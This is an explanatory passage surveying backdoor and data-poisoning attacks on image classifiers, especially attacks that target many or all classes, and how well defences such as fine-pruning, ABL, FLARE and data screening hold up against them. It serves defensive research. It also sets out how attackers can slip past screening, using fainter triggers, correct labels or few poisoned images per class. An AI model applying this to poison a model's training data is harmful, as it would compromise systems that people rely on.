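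The people who designed the attacks also chose these tests and settings, and had little reason to look for the best defence. Schneider and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on removing BadNets from ImageNet-1K models, and found no significant improvement when they tried others for fine-tuning and fine-pruning. But settings that work against one trigger may not work against a thousand. They also had to limit pruning to 0.1% to keep the accuracy loss below two points. When they let fine-tuning reduce accuracy further, the ASR also fell further, roughly in proportion. A model owner who seriously feared a backdoor might accept that loss of accuracy.

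Schneider and colleagues then measured how much clean data fine-tuning needs to remove the Universal Backdoor completely within the two-point limit. They used a ResNet-18 trained with 2,000 altered images and raised the learning rate to make use of the extra data. Removing the backdoor took about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images. Few victims could check that many by hand. Even 1% of the researchers' 6,000-class dataset is 78,000 images.

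The figure applies to plain fine-tuning and to the weakest of the three patch backdoors tested. Removing a stronger backdoor might take more clean data, though a better removal method might reduce the amount required. Complete removal is also a demanding standard, since an owner might accept an ASR of 10%. Still, the result is a problem for removal methods in general. According to *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), most of the best ones assume the defender has a small clean dataset, and recent evaluations confirm that having enough clean data matters.

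Yin and colleagues report that defenses failed in similar ways against FFCBA. As fine-pruning removed more of the network, accuracy fell faster than the ASR. CBD and ABL, which aim to train a clean model directly on poisoned data, also left the ASR high.

### Defences tested on several targets

ABL looks for training images whose loss falls unusually quickly, because a single-target trigger is easier to learn than ordinary features. But Wang and colleagues found that with ten targets and one trigger, altered images had a higher loss than clean ones early in training. They tested ABL and five other defences on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. With one target, all six cut the ASR from 97.4% to about 12% or less. One of them, The Victim and the Beneficiary, left an ASR of 0.7% with one target, 4.6% with two, 58.9% with five and 85.4% with ten.

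Some defences still worked with ten targets at lower poisoning rates. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the data, ABL lowered the ASR from 43.8% to 2.3%. At 0.6%, the ASR was still 44.1% after ABL. Attacks that cover every class often use rates close to 0.2%, so ABL may be more useful against them than its failures at higher rates suggest. However, these attacks used a single trigger.

Few defences from 2025 and 2026 seem to have been designed for attacks with many target classes. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) normally requires the target class as an input, but it also offers a variant that does not. Against an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, this variant did about as well as the standard version did when given the target for each class.

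The clearest success comes from graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network, such as the users of a social media site. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) presents PRAETORIAN, a defence that first scores how far each member deviates from normal, ignoring labels. It then groups the most suspicious members by label, so the defender doesn't need to know how many targets there are. In tests with several targets, it cut the ASR of one attack from 90.4% to 0.0% and of another from 96.0% to 2.2%, while maintaining accuracy. Scoring without labels should also help with images, but these attacks alter the connections and features of a graph, so the figures don't apply to images.

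*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) uses the probabilities that a backdoored model gives to classes other than its top choice. If a trigger makes the model classify a dog as a truck, "dog" is often its second choice. With BadNets, the true class was among the top two for more than 80% of triggered images. The method trains a second model on the first model's outputs, leaving out the class each image is labeled with. The two models then learn from each other on a small clean dataset. Because the omitted class depends only on each image's label, the defender doesn't have to identify a target class. The method could therefore work against an attack that targets every class, but Huo and Wolter tested it only on six attacks with one target each.

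The lack of tests with many targets is one of several gaps in how backdoor defences are evaluated. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on these defences in *The Last Line of Defense* (2025). Over 73% of the papers evaluated their methods on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth used ImageNet-1K. The papers rarely considered clean-label attacks and almost never considered an attacker who knows the defence. In their own experiments, more than 3,000 in all, Abad and colleagues used five attacks that normally have a single target.

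### Checking the training data

Since the attacker can change only the data, the most direct defence is to check the data before training. Yet fewer than 5% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work at that stage.

Provenance means knowing where each example came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Dataset maintainers added fingerprint checks for this purpose after Carlini and colleagues' warning. The checks limit how many images an outsider can alter, which most hinders attacks that need many samples per class. They don't help if the attacker altered an image before anyone recorded its fingerprint.

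In principle, checks for wrong labels work no matter how many classes are targets. For example, Turner and colleagues' search for high-loss images doesn't depend on one class looking unusual. An attacker can avoid such checks by leaving the labels correct, but without a surrogate model this can require altering many more images per class.

Screening for visible patterns makes the strongest triggers harder to use. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that such screening works against many patches and dirty-label attacks, and Schneider and colleagues accept that it might catch theirs. A defender would have to search across classes to find their patches, because the few altered images in one class are easier to overlook than 2,000 images with a grid of squares in the same corner. SPECTRE, an earlier screening method, removes images from only one class, so it could find at most 0.1% of the altered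 images in ImageNet-1K. If screening forces the attacker to use fainter triggers, the attack needs more altered images per class to succeed as often.

Faint changes are harder to find, but a network's internal features may reveal a change that many images share. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) first trains a model on the suspect data. For each image, it records the most abnormal value in every feature map (the output of one filter) across all hidden layers. It compresses these values, leaves out the last layers if they mainly separate the ordinary classes, and splits the dataset into two clusters. The more compact and stable cluster should contain the altered images, because they share the trigger.

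Hou and colleagues report that this defense needs no clean data and works against 22 attacks, including all-to-all ones. But an all-to-all attack has only one trigger, and they poisoned 10% of the data in their tests. A thousand unrelated triggers with two images each would be unlikely to form a single compact cluster. The Universal Backdoor's triggers might, because they all consist of the same squares.

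Screening can fail even if it finds most of the altered images. In *DataElixir* (2023), an older method called spectral signatures removed 80% of the BadNets images from CIFAR-10, and a model trained on the rest still had an ASR of 98%. An attack that uses few images per class can lose far fewer of them and still work. Random patches on ImageNet-1K worked with eight altered images per class but not with five, so removing three of the eight might have stopped the attack. The Universal Backdoor would still work after that loss, since it works fairly well with only two images per class.

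False alarms may also matter less than their number suggests. *DataElixir*'s own method, which uses an image generator to clean the data, found 92.8% of the altered images in a clean-label attack and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At those rates, screening ImageNet-1K for 2,000 altered images would flag about 49,000 clean ones. Checking them by hand would take a lot of work, but a developer could discard them and lose less than 4% of the data. Nobody has shown that the method works as well on an every-class attack.

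A developer with limited resources might want to check only the sensitive classes, such as stop signs. A person could feasibly check a class of 1,280 images and would notice most of the wrong labels. But because poison transfers between classes, one overlooked image can be enough to backdoor the class if the attacker has altered many images elsewhere. The attack does fail on some classes. With five altered images per class, the Universal Backdoor's median ASR was 100% but its minimum was zero. However, the developer can't tell which classes are safe without knowing the triggers.

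Schneider and colleagues left one altered image in each class they measured in their transfer experiment, so removing every altered image from a sensitive class might still protect that class. This defense should work best against clean-label attacks, which can teach the network a class's trigger only through images of that class. The developer would have to verify the pixels of every image in the class, not just the labels.
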